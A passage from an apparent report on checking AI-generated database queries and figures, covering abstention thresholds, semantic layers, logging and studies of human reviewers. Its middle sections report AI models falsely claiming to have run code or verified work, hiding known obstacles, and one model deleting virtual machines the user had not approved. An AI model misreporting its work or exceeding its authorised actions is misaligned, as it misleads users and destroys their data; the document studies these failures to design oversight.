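| Answer everything | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| Answer if all three checks accept | 49 | 10 | 41 |

The checks removed 17 wrong answers and 24 right ones. The accuracy of the remaining answers rose from 73% to 83%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the harm a wrong answer does. TrustSQL, a benchmark from 2024, makes that choice explicit by subtracting a penalty X for each wrong answer:

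score = (right answers − X × wrong answers) / all questions

A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −X. With X = 1, answering everything scores 0.46 and the checked system scores 0.39. With X = 2, answering everything scores 0.19 and the checked system scores 0.29. The checks become worthwhile when X is more than about 1.4.

With X = 10, the scores are −1.97 and −0.51, so a system that never answered would beat both. An answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right is above X/(1 + X), which is 67% for X = 2 and 91% for X = 10. The checked system's 83% is high enough for X = 2 but not for X = 10. A penalty of 1 might suit a shop owner who wants a rough idea of yesterday's sales, but an accountant preparing a tax return would need a much higher one.

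### The least a system must decline

There is a minimum amount of abstention that even a perfect check can't avoid. Suppose a system would be wrong on a share m of all questions, and its developer wants at most a share a of the answers it gives to be wrong. In the best case, every question it declines is one it would have got wrong. If it declines a share b, the error rate among its answers is (m − b)/(1 − b). Keeping this at or below a requires:

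b ≥ (m − a)/(1 − a)

For m = 0.20 and a = 0.05, the minimum is 0.15/0.95, or about 16% of questions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues credit the bound to Kotte, who proved it for methods that make no assumptions about how the data are distributed.

Real checks require far more abstention than perfect ones because they also reject many correct queries. The system tested by Alrashed and colleagues declined 41% of questions to reduce the share of its answers that were wrong from 27% to 17%. Checks that rejected only wrong queries would have achieved the same reduction by declining about 12%.

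### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

A developer with a confidence score still has to decide how high it must be before the system answers. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing that threshold so that the error rate stays below a stated limit on average. Liu, Qiao and colleagues applied it to agreement scores with a limit of 10%:

1. Take a set of calibration questions, for which the right answers are known. They used a random half of the 508 questions, or 254.
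2. Run the system on each question and record its confidence and whether its answer is right.
3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers the system would give if it answered only at or above that level of confidence.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that keeps (wrong answers + 1)/(number of questions + 1) within the limit. With 254 questions and a 10% limit, it can allow up to 24 wrong answers.
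5. Use that threshold for new questions. If no threshold meets the limit, decline them all.

The extra 1 in step 4 allows for a new question that the system gets wrong.

This limit is a share of all questions, and abstentions count as harmless. If a system answers only half the questions, a limit of 10% allows up to 20% of its answers to be wrong. The bound in the last subsection uses a stricter measure, the share of given answers that are wrong. When errors are measured as a share of all questions, a system that is wrong 20% of the time needs to decline at least 15% of questions to bring its error rate down to 5%.

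The guarantee also requires new questions to come from the same mix as the calibration questions. A threshold set on routine sales questions may fail when staff start asking about a newly acquired business.

### Why a 10% limit allowed almost twice as many errors

The method takes the "right" or "wrong" label in step 2 as given. To find out how much this matters, Liu, Qiao and colleagues had two SQL experts judge the answers of two models. The experts had to run the queries, but didn't see the reference queries or the benchmark's verdicts. In 97.9% of cases, they agreed on whether the answer was right.

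The researchers set the threshold on half the questions and measured errors on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. These are the average shares of all questions that received a wrong answer:

| Who or what judged the answers | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's single database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Test suite of many databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

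The threshold worked as designed when measured against the labels used to set it. But those labels came from the usual execution-accuracy test, and they matched the experts' judgments on only about four fifths of the answers.

Some labels were wrong because of lucky matches, and others because of faulty reference queries. One faulty reference query is meant to return the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. It lists the names of cat owners and dog owners separately and keeps the names on both lists, so it would wrongly return "Anna" if one Anna had only a cat and another had only a dog. A model that makes the same mistake gets the label "right".

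Correct answers can also be labelled wrong. The reference query for Timmothy Ward's phone number searches for his name in lower case and finds nothing, so a model that returns his number is labelled wrong. But among the answers the system gave, wrong answers labelled right were more common. They made the system look safer than it was, so the method set the threshold too low.

A test suite catches some lucky matches, but it relies on the same reference queries. According to the experts, 17.7% of the XiYan-32B answers that the suite accepted were wrong, and only 36.8% of those it rejected were. Using the suite for both the agreement scores and the labels lowered the expert-judged error rate by 1.4 to 4.6 points, but the rate stayed above 10%.

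The exact expert figures depend on how the researchers treated questions with no clear answer. The figures above use the suite's verdict for these. Under every alternative they tried, the error rate was still at least 6 points higher than the benchmark's labels indicated. The study covers only one family of benchmarks, so the gap may differ elsewhere. A company can avoid the problem by having people who know its data label the calibration answers, but the limit is only as reliable as their judgements.

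### Building queries from approved measures

A company can write down the right definition of net sales instead of trying to detect wrong ones. A semantic layer is a set of business measures and table links that people have defined and approved. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) distinguishes two forms. One is a document that the model reads before it writes SQL. The other is software, such as Cube or the dbt Semantic Layer, that builds the SQL itself from the approved definitions.

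With the second form, the shop's analyst would define net sales once, as the total of all orders minus the total of all refunds, with each table added up separately. If the owner asks "What were net sales to Ana?", the model doesn't write SQL. It fills in a short request:

```yaml
measure: net_sales
filter:
  customer: Ana
```

The software looks up the definition, adds the filter to both totals and produces the SQL. The database returns 150 − 30 = 120. The model can't join the tables on the wrong column, because the software writes the join. If the model requests a measure that doesn't exist, such as "profit", the software returns an error.

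Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested only the first form. They used a public retail dataset with 25 tables and wrote 100 questions, from simple totals to ambiguous business terms. Three models answered each question twice, once with the schema alone and once with the schema and a document of about 9,000 characters. Each model had one attempt and could not run its query before submitting it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the results with those of the reference queries. The researchers excluded one question because its reference query needed too much memory.

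| Model | Schema only | Schema and document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

The gains are too large to be due to chance. For Claude Opus 4.7, the document corrected 22 wrong answers and made five right answers wrong. It helped most where the schema doesn't indicate the right method. For instance, the inventory table records each product's stock every day. Without the document, models often added up all the days and got totals about a thousand times too high. They also took "last quarter" to mean the last quarter before today, although the data end in 2009.

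Both researchers work for Cube, which sells a semantic layer, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have published their questions, queries and code so that others can check it. The analyst who wrote the document knew the data and had seen earlier versions of the questions, and a document written without that knowledge might cover fewer of the points tested. In the EntSQL tests described earlier, where the questions came from real requests, full documents of business rules raised Claude Code's accuracy by only nine points, to 15.9%.

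Rumiantsau and Fokeev argue that a semantic layer, which is software that enforces the definitions, should do at least as well as a document. This doesn't follow from their results, because a model with a document can still attempt any question, while a semantic layer has to refuse questions outside its definitions. They cite a test of a semantic layer by dbt Labs, another vendor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.2% with the semantic layer and 90.0% when writing SQL for the same prepared data, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 100% and 84.1%. Most failures with the semantic layer were refusals, while most failures with SQL were wrong numbers. The definitions covered most of the test questions, so the high scores are little evidence of how well the models would answer questions from a company's staff that fall outside those definitions.

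### Keeping the model away from the figure

Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, applies the same idea to the whole conversation. Wu's rule is that any component that can make things up "may influence which question the system answers, never which value it returns". Wu led the development of a system of this kind at Apple, where retail sales staff used it for about two years. It worked in five steps:

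1. The system picks out what the user has specified, such as a product or a city, and asks for anything missing. A language model phrases these questions.
2. Ordinary software looks for a matching question among a few thousand templates written in advance.
3. The system shows the user the complete question, for example "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?", and asks whether it is correct.
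4. Once the user agrees, fixed code turns the template into SQL and the database runs it.
5. The system puts the result into a sentence.

The same confirmed question always produces the same SQL. If no template fits, the system suggests the closest questions it can answer. Wu calls this structural abstention. The system doesn't need a confidence score to decline, because it can't write a query for a question outside its templates.

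This can expose problems that a model writing SQL might miss. In Wu's example, a user asks for sales at premium-tier stores and standard authorised stores in one city. Some stores belong to both groups, so adding the two totals would count their sales twice. The system detects the overlap and prompts the user to choose one group at a time.

Wu explains the system's design but reports no accuracy figures, and the team never recorded how often the system answered, asked for more detail or declined.

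The company eventually moved to a tool-using model that looks up names and dates and then writes the SQL. Wu sees this as support for the original idea because the database still did the arithmetic. But a model that writes the query also influences the value, for example by choosing the wrong join, and the rule was meant to prevent that influence. The new system could answer a wider range of questions, but Wu's comparison lists "fluent wrong answer" as its failure mode.

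### What approved definitions cost

The most obvious drawback of this design is that it can answer fewer questions. Wu advises against it when users can read the query themselves, when most questions are new, or when a refusal does more harm than a mistake. A sales team that asks for the same ten figures every week loses little, but an analyst investigating why sales fell in March may need a combination of data that nobody has defined.

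Someone also has to write and maintain the definitions. Wu's team spent about a year on development before the system went into use. A mistake in a definition causes a silent error in every answer that uses it, and a correct definition can become wrong when the business changes. If the shop starts giving some refunds as store credit and records them in a new table, its approved "net_sales" will be too high until the analyst updates it. But the analyst has only one definition to correct, and can read the list of definitions to see what the system covers.

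Finally, the model can choose the wrong approved measure. If the shop has defined both gross and net sales, and the owner asks for "sales" meaning net sales, the model might request gross sales instead. The software would then correctly compute 230, but that isn't the figure the owner wanted. Filters can also be wrong. Wu's system used a person's past questions to fill in missing details, so "phone sales yesterday" could become phone sales in the city that person usually asked about.

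Showing the full question before running it gives the user a chance to notice a misreading, but only if the wording makes clear which meaning was used. "Total sales" would not help the shop's owner, while "the value of all orders, before refunds" might. Wu warns that a confirmation that omits how a financial figure is calculated is worse than none, because it gives the user false confidence.

A company can recover some of the lost coverage by letting a model write SQL when no approved definition fits. Wu recommends showing users when this happens, because those answers have the error rates of ordinary text-to-SQL.

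## What people still have to check

Before anyone relies on a figure from a generated program, somebody has to answer five questions about it. Ordinary software can answer some of them and help with the others:

| Question | What software can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Was the code run? | Record every run in a log | Whether a problem during the run affects the answer |
| Is the reported number the one the code returned? | Insert the result into the text | Whether the words around the number describe it correctly |
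| Was the code permitted to run? | Block changes and limit what the code can read | Who should have access to what |
| Is the data sound? | Look for duplicates, gaps and unusual values | Whether an odd record is a mistake |
| Does the query answer the question? | Flag some suspicious queries | Whether this is the figure the person wanted |

The last question depends mostly on judgement, and in studies of people checking queries, they often got it wrong.

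### Was the code run?

A model can have an interpreter and not use it, in which case the user gets an answer worked out without running code. In the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python and usually wrote a short script for each sum. It still got some sums wrong, and in those cases it had either not used the tool or had miscopied the tool's answer.

Some models have also claimed to run code when they couldn't. In April 2025 Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often did this. It once wrote that it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. Halstead and Westover gave a related model, o3-mini, a program and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They use the case to show that models sometimes claim to have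 done work they can't do.

Newer models have made false claims about their work too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol editing a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. According to the news site Forkast, the model had not done that work.

It is hard to tell whether a model makes such claims deliberately. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports on 16 models that worked as agents for dozens to hundreds of hours. They produced many self-serving falsehoods, but the observers never found a model that stated an intention to lie in its reasoning and then lied. A reviewer can use a log to check whether the run happened without knowing the model's intention.

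The software that runs the code has to write this log, since a model can produce text that looks like a log entry. For the shop's net sales, an entry might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 1842 |
| Time | 5 December 2026, 09:14 |
| Account | shop_reports |
| Query | the full SQL text |
| Status | completed |
| Result | net_sales = 200 |

If the model says it ran a query and a complete log has no matching entry, the claim is false.

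The log should also keep both the model's first draft of each query and the user's final version, so that a company can tell whether its reviewers are useful. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) compared people using a text-to-SQL product with people writing SQL by hand. The researchers had each user's final query but not the model's first draft, so they couldn't count how many of the model's mistakes the users had corrected.

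### Problems the model doesn't mention

Code can also run on incomplete data. Suppose the shop keeps its refunds in a separate file and the file is missing. A model might add up the orders, treat refunds as zero and report net sales of 230 instead of 200. The log would show a completed run, and the reported number would match the code's output.

In November 2026 OpenAI found that its newest models had become more likely to leave out such problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Its overview describes the omitted obstacles as "known", which means the models noticed them but didn't report them (Mowshowitz's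 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026, goes through the overview point by point).

Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Developers can also use ordinary software to report errors instead of relying on the model. If a program tries to open a missing file, the interpreter returns an error, which the software can attach to the answer. The shop's owner would then see "Net sales were 230" next to "refunds file not found", and would still have to decide whether the figure was usable.

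A missing file causes an error only if the program tries to open it. A model might list the folder, find no refunds file and write code that calculates net sales from the orders alone. No error occurs, so somebody has to give the system a list of the files that a net sales calculation requires.

### Is the reported number the one returned?

Software can prevent the copying errors that Bie and colleagues found by inserting the result itself. The model writes a sentence with a placeholder:

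```text
Net sales were {run_1842.net_sales}.
```

The software replaces the placeholder with the value from the log. It can also reject any sentence where the model typed a figure itself, although it needs exceptions for dates and product names.

Percentages and differences need particular care. Suppose a query returns sales of 200 for this month and 160 for last month, and the model writes that sales rose by 25%. That is correct, since 40/160 = 25%, but the model did the division itself, while the rest of the report uses database results. It is safer to have the query calculate the percentage too.

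Even when software inserts the numbers, the rest of the sentence can be wrong. The software could print the query's date range beside the figure, but a person would still have to check that the range matches the wording.

Ipeirotis and Zheng applied a similar rule to their research. Earlier versions of their analysis relied partly on values that research assistants recorded by hand. They rebuilt the analysis with AI coding agents, which wrote scripts to produce every reported number from the raw data. Before submitting the paper, they reran everything from a fresh copy of the databases and got the same numbers.

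Repeating a calculation doesn't show that it was the right one, so Ipeirotis and Zheng also compared their 12 reference queries with the questions the participants saw. They found that one query belonged to a different question and would have returned the same wrong reference answer every time they ran the scripts.

### Was the code permitted to run?

Reviewing a query after it has run may be too late to prevent harm, so administrators set limits beforehand. They can give the model a database account that can read tables but not change them, so that a command to delete refunds would fail. They can also hide certain tables and stop queries that run too long. For Python, developers can run the code in an isolated environment with no access to the internet or the company's other files.

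The limits have to match what the person authorised. The GPT-5.6 system card describes a user who let GPT-5.6 Sol delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3, which are computers simulated in software. When the model couldn't find those names where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped programs running on them and removed working copies of files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

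The user had not approved this, but the model's account evidently had the access to do it. Software could have restricted the account to the three named machines, or required the user to confirm any others. Either would have worked without detecting the model's mistake.

Read-only access prevents damage but can still expose private data. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll table might ask for the average salary in a department with one member. If the model's account can read payroll, the database returns that person's salary. Running the query with the employee's own access rights prevents this, provided somebody has set those rights correctly.

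### Is the data sound?

Before anyone uses the data, software can routinely check that every order id is unique, every refund refers to an existing order, no amount is missing and the latest order is recent. It can also compare today's row count with yesterday's, which would show if half the orders had failed to load.

Some problems need a person who knows what happened. In the example from the first section, a clerk enters Ben's order for 80 twice, and net sales come to 280. If both entries have the same order id, the uniqueness test finds the error. If the second entry has a new id, the table contains two ordinary orders from the same customer for the same amount. Software can flag the pair as a possible duplicate, but Ben may have bought the same thing twice. The owner can find out by checking the delivery records or asking Ben.

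Comparing a total with an independent figure can expose several kinds of error at once. If the shop's card and cash payments came to 200 after refunds, both the duplicate order and the faulty join on customer, which returned 320, would stand out. The person checking doesn't need to know SQL. But this works only for totals that someone else also records, and late payments and bank fees can hide small errors.

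### Can people find and fix a wrong query?

*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people repair wrong SQL. The 26 participants were students and others from a university campus. Nine were new to SQL, ten had some knowledge of it and seven were experienced. Each had 45 minutes to correct as many queries as possible, and completed 22 on average. All the queries were real mistakes that three older text-to-SQL models had made on Spider.

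For each query, the researchers randomly offered one of four ways to work:

- Participants edited the SQL directly, with no other help.
- A tool called DIY split the query into smaller queries, explained each one in words and showed its result. It also let participants replace a wrong column or value from a menu.
- SQLVis drew a diagram of the tables and columns in the query.
- MISP, a chatbot, asked about possible errors and rewrote the query from the replies.

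| Method | Queries corrected | Average time | Participants who found it most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 55% | 110 seconds | 7 |
| Step-by-step explanation | 56% | 111 seconds | 13 |
| Diagram | 60% | 116 seconds | 5 |
| Chatbot | 53% | 129 seconds | 1 |

The differences in accuracy (p = 0.82) and time (p = 0.52) were well within what chance would produce. Half the participants preferred the step-by-step explanation, even though it made little difference to how many queries they corrected. Difficulty mattered much more than the method. Participants corrected 73% of the easy queries, 63% of the medium ones and 30% of the hard ones.

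The chatbot was the least popular method, partly because it introduced new mistakes. One participant asked it to change a column in the SELECT clause, and it changed a column in the join as well.

The test may have underestimated the tools. If a participant ignored the tool and edited the SQL by hand, the researchers counted that query under direct editing. Experienced participants did this more often, using the step-by-step tool on 53% of the queries where it was available, compared with 86% for novices. The direct-editing group therefore probably contained a larger share of work by experienced people.

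The study also doesn't show how often people would notice an error during normal work, because every query was wrong and the participants' task was to fix it. A reviewer who has just approved twenty correct queries may read the next one less carefully.

It is also unclear which mistakes people find hardest. Ning and colleagues conclude that people did better on errors confined to one part of a query, such as a wrong search value, than on errors involving several tables. But they report a success rate for wrong values of 61% in one breakdown and 33% in another.

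### Do people who know SQL catch the errors?

Ipeirotis and Zheng recruited 20 people with SQL skills through a freelancing website and randomly split them into two groups of ten. One group used a commercial text-to-SQL system based on GPT-4o, which the study calls SQL-LLM, and could read and edit the generated SQL before running it. The other group wrote SQL by hand in the standard editor of Snowflake, a database system. Both groups answered the same 12 BIRD questions on the same data.

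| | SQL-LLM | SQL written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 418 seconds | 629 seconds |
| Correct answers, out of 120 | 55 (46%) | 77 (64%) |
| Wrong answers that ran and returned a plausible result | 34 | 26 |
| Wrong answers with an error message | 11 | 12 |
| Wrong answers with an empty result | 5 | 2 |
| No answer | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong answers the researchers could not classify | 4 | 2 |
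| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

A statistical model that adjusted for question difficulty estimated a time saving of 31%. The gap in accuracy is less certain. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from a 39-point disadvantage to a 2-point advantage for SQL-LLM (p = 0.08). Part of the gap came from one session in which the system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Without that participant, accuracy was 50% with SQL-LLM and 64% without it. The study therefore gives no sign that SQL-LLM improved accuracy, but it doesn't prove that accuracy fell.

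When a query ran and returned a plausible result, the answer was still wrong in 34 of 89 cases (38%) with SQL-LLM and in 26 of 103 (25%) with hand-written SQL, excluding six unclassified answers. Participants had submitted all of these wrong answers as final.

For the question "How many authors are named Adam?", four of the ten SQL-LLM users submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name. The query also counted people called Adams, such as Abigail Adams and Douglas Adams, so it returned 39 instead of 21. Anyone who looked at the matching names would have seen the mistake, but the query returned only the count.

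Every question came with a hint naming the columns and operations to use, which should have made the task easier for both groups. But participants received $100 regardless of their accuracy, while an analyst who presents a wrong figure to a manager may have more to lose. GPT-4o is also an old model. Newer ones should write fewer wrong queries, but nothing in the study suggests that people would catch a larger share of them.

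### Confidence and correctness

Ipeirotis and Zheng asked participants to speak their thoughts aloud, and got usable recordings from 11 of them. Two hired analysts marked remarks that expressed satisfaction or confusion. The researchers then compared the remarks with the results:

| | SQL-LLM | SQL written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the participant expressed satisfaction | 57% | 65% |
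| Correct when the participant did not | 38% | 67% |
| Correct when the participant expressed confusion | 31% | 57% |
| Correct when the participant did not | 67% | 88% |

Satisfaction was not a reliable sign of a correct answer in either group. The gap between 57% and 38% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43), and the figures come from only four SQL-LLM users. Some remarks were about an intermediate step rather than the final answer.

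In both groups, wrong answers were more common when people were confused. This pattern also comes from a small number of people, but a reviewer who finds a query confusing has a good reason to ask a colleague, even if the result looks believable.

In the recordings, people writing SQL by hand usually explored the tables first. SQL-LLM suggested the relevant tables, and two of its four recorded users mainly checked columns after receiving a query. On hard questions, the two groups checked the schema about equally often. SQL-LLM therefore seems to have saved people some searching on easier questions, but they still needed to understand the database to judge the answer.

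### Readers who don't know SQL

Many people who use these systems can't check a query by reading it. Ipeirotis and Zheng summarise earlier work that tested such users, though they did not test any themselves. With NaLIR, an older system that accepts questions in English, people with little knowledge of SQL completed 88 of 98 tasks, compared with 56 using a search interface based on filters. This suggests that these systems can help people get answers they would otherwise struggle to get, but it doesn't show that those people can recognise a wrong answer.

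A plain-language explanation can help only if it describes what the query actually does. For the shop's faulty join, a model might write, "This adds up all orders and subtracts all refunds." The owner would accept this because it is what the query should do. A literal explanation would be, "This matches each order with every refund given to the same customer, then adds up the amounts in the matched rows." DIY creates its explanations by applying fixed templates to the SQL, which makes them more likely to be literal. But in an early study, some users struggled to follow its explanations of joins.

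The owner might find a comparison of row counts easier to understand. The orders table has three rows, but the faulty query adds up five. She can ask why without knowing what a left join is. The system could also show her the five rows, in which orders 1 and 2 each appear twice.

Better explanations may improve accuracy as well as confidence. Ipeirotis and Zheng report the results of a 30-person study of SQLucid, a system that explains each part of a query, highlights the link between the explanation and the SQL, and lets users edit it:

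| System | Accuracy | Confidence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| SQLucid | 85% | 6.4 |
| DIY | 67% | 5.3 |
| MISP | 56% | 3.8 |

SQLucid also narrowed the gap between novices and experts. This result is more encouraging than that of Ning and colleagues, who found the step-by-step explanation no better than editing the SQL directly. But the two studies used different tasks, and the SQLucid figures come from comparisons with other tools rather than with plain SQL.

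These averages don't show whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With SQLucid, 15% of answers were wrong and the average confidence was close to the maximum. If users were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, their confidence wouldn't help them decide which to recheck. A better test would give people a mix of right and wrong queries, with and without explanations, and count how many of each they accepted.

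### How much there is to review

A detector can reduce the number of answers people have to read, but it leaves some errors behind. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A detector judges 75% of the answers correctly, whether they are right or wrong:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 225 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 675 | 700 |
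| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The reviewer reads 300 answers, three quarters of which are right. Even if she corrects all 75 wrong ones, 25 of the other 700 (3.6%) remain wrong.

People don't correct every wrong query they see. At the 56% average success rate in the test by Ning and colleagues, she would repair 42 of the 75 and leave 33 wrong. With the 25 the detector missed, 58 wrong answers would remain. If she also mistakenly changed 5% of the 225 right answers, she would add about 11 more. Checking the 300 answers at just under two minutes each would take her almost ten hours.

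These figures are rough, because an analyst who knows the company's data might do much better than the study's participants. She might also need longer for each query, especially if she has to ask what the user meant.

If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, about one flag in 17 would mark an actual error, and the reviewer might start to dismiss the flags.

She could also check a random sample of the answers the detector passed. In the original example, 25 of the 700 are wrong, but a sample of 50 would contain none of them about 16% of the time. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the rest are right. Choosing answers by the harm an error would do is more useful.

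Reviewing queries can save work when people ask the same questions repeatedly. If 1,000 answers come from 50 saved queries that each ran 20 times, the reviewer has 50 queries to read. She still needs to check the data for each run and recheck the queries when the business changes.

### Checking a direct answer

To check a direct answer of 200 for the shop's net sales, a reviewer has to find the five amounts in the two tables and redo the calculation. With fifty thousand orders, the additions would take nearly 14 hours at one per second. In practice she would write a query and use its result instead of the direct answer.

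A chain of thought helps the person checking an answer only if it lists every amount the model used, and that person still has to compare the amounts with the original rows.

For a very short table, a directly stated answer may be easier to check than a query. The shop's owner can add three orders and subtract two refunds with a calculator, but she may not know why the query requires a left join.

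If the 1,000 were direct answers about large tables, a detector with the same accuracy would again flag 300, and the reviewer would have to redo 300 calculations.
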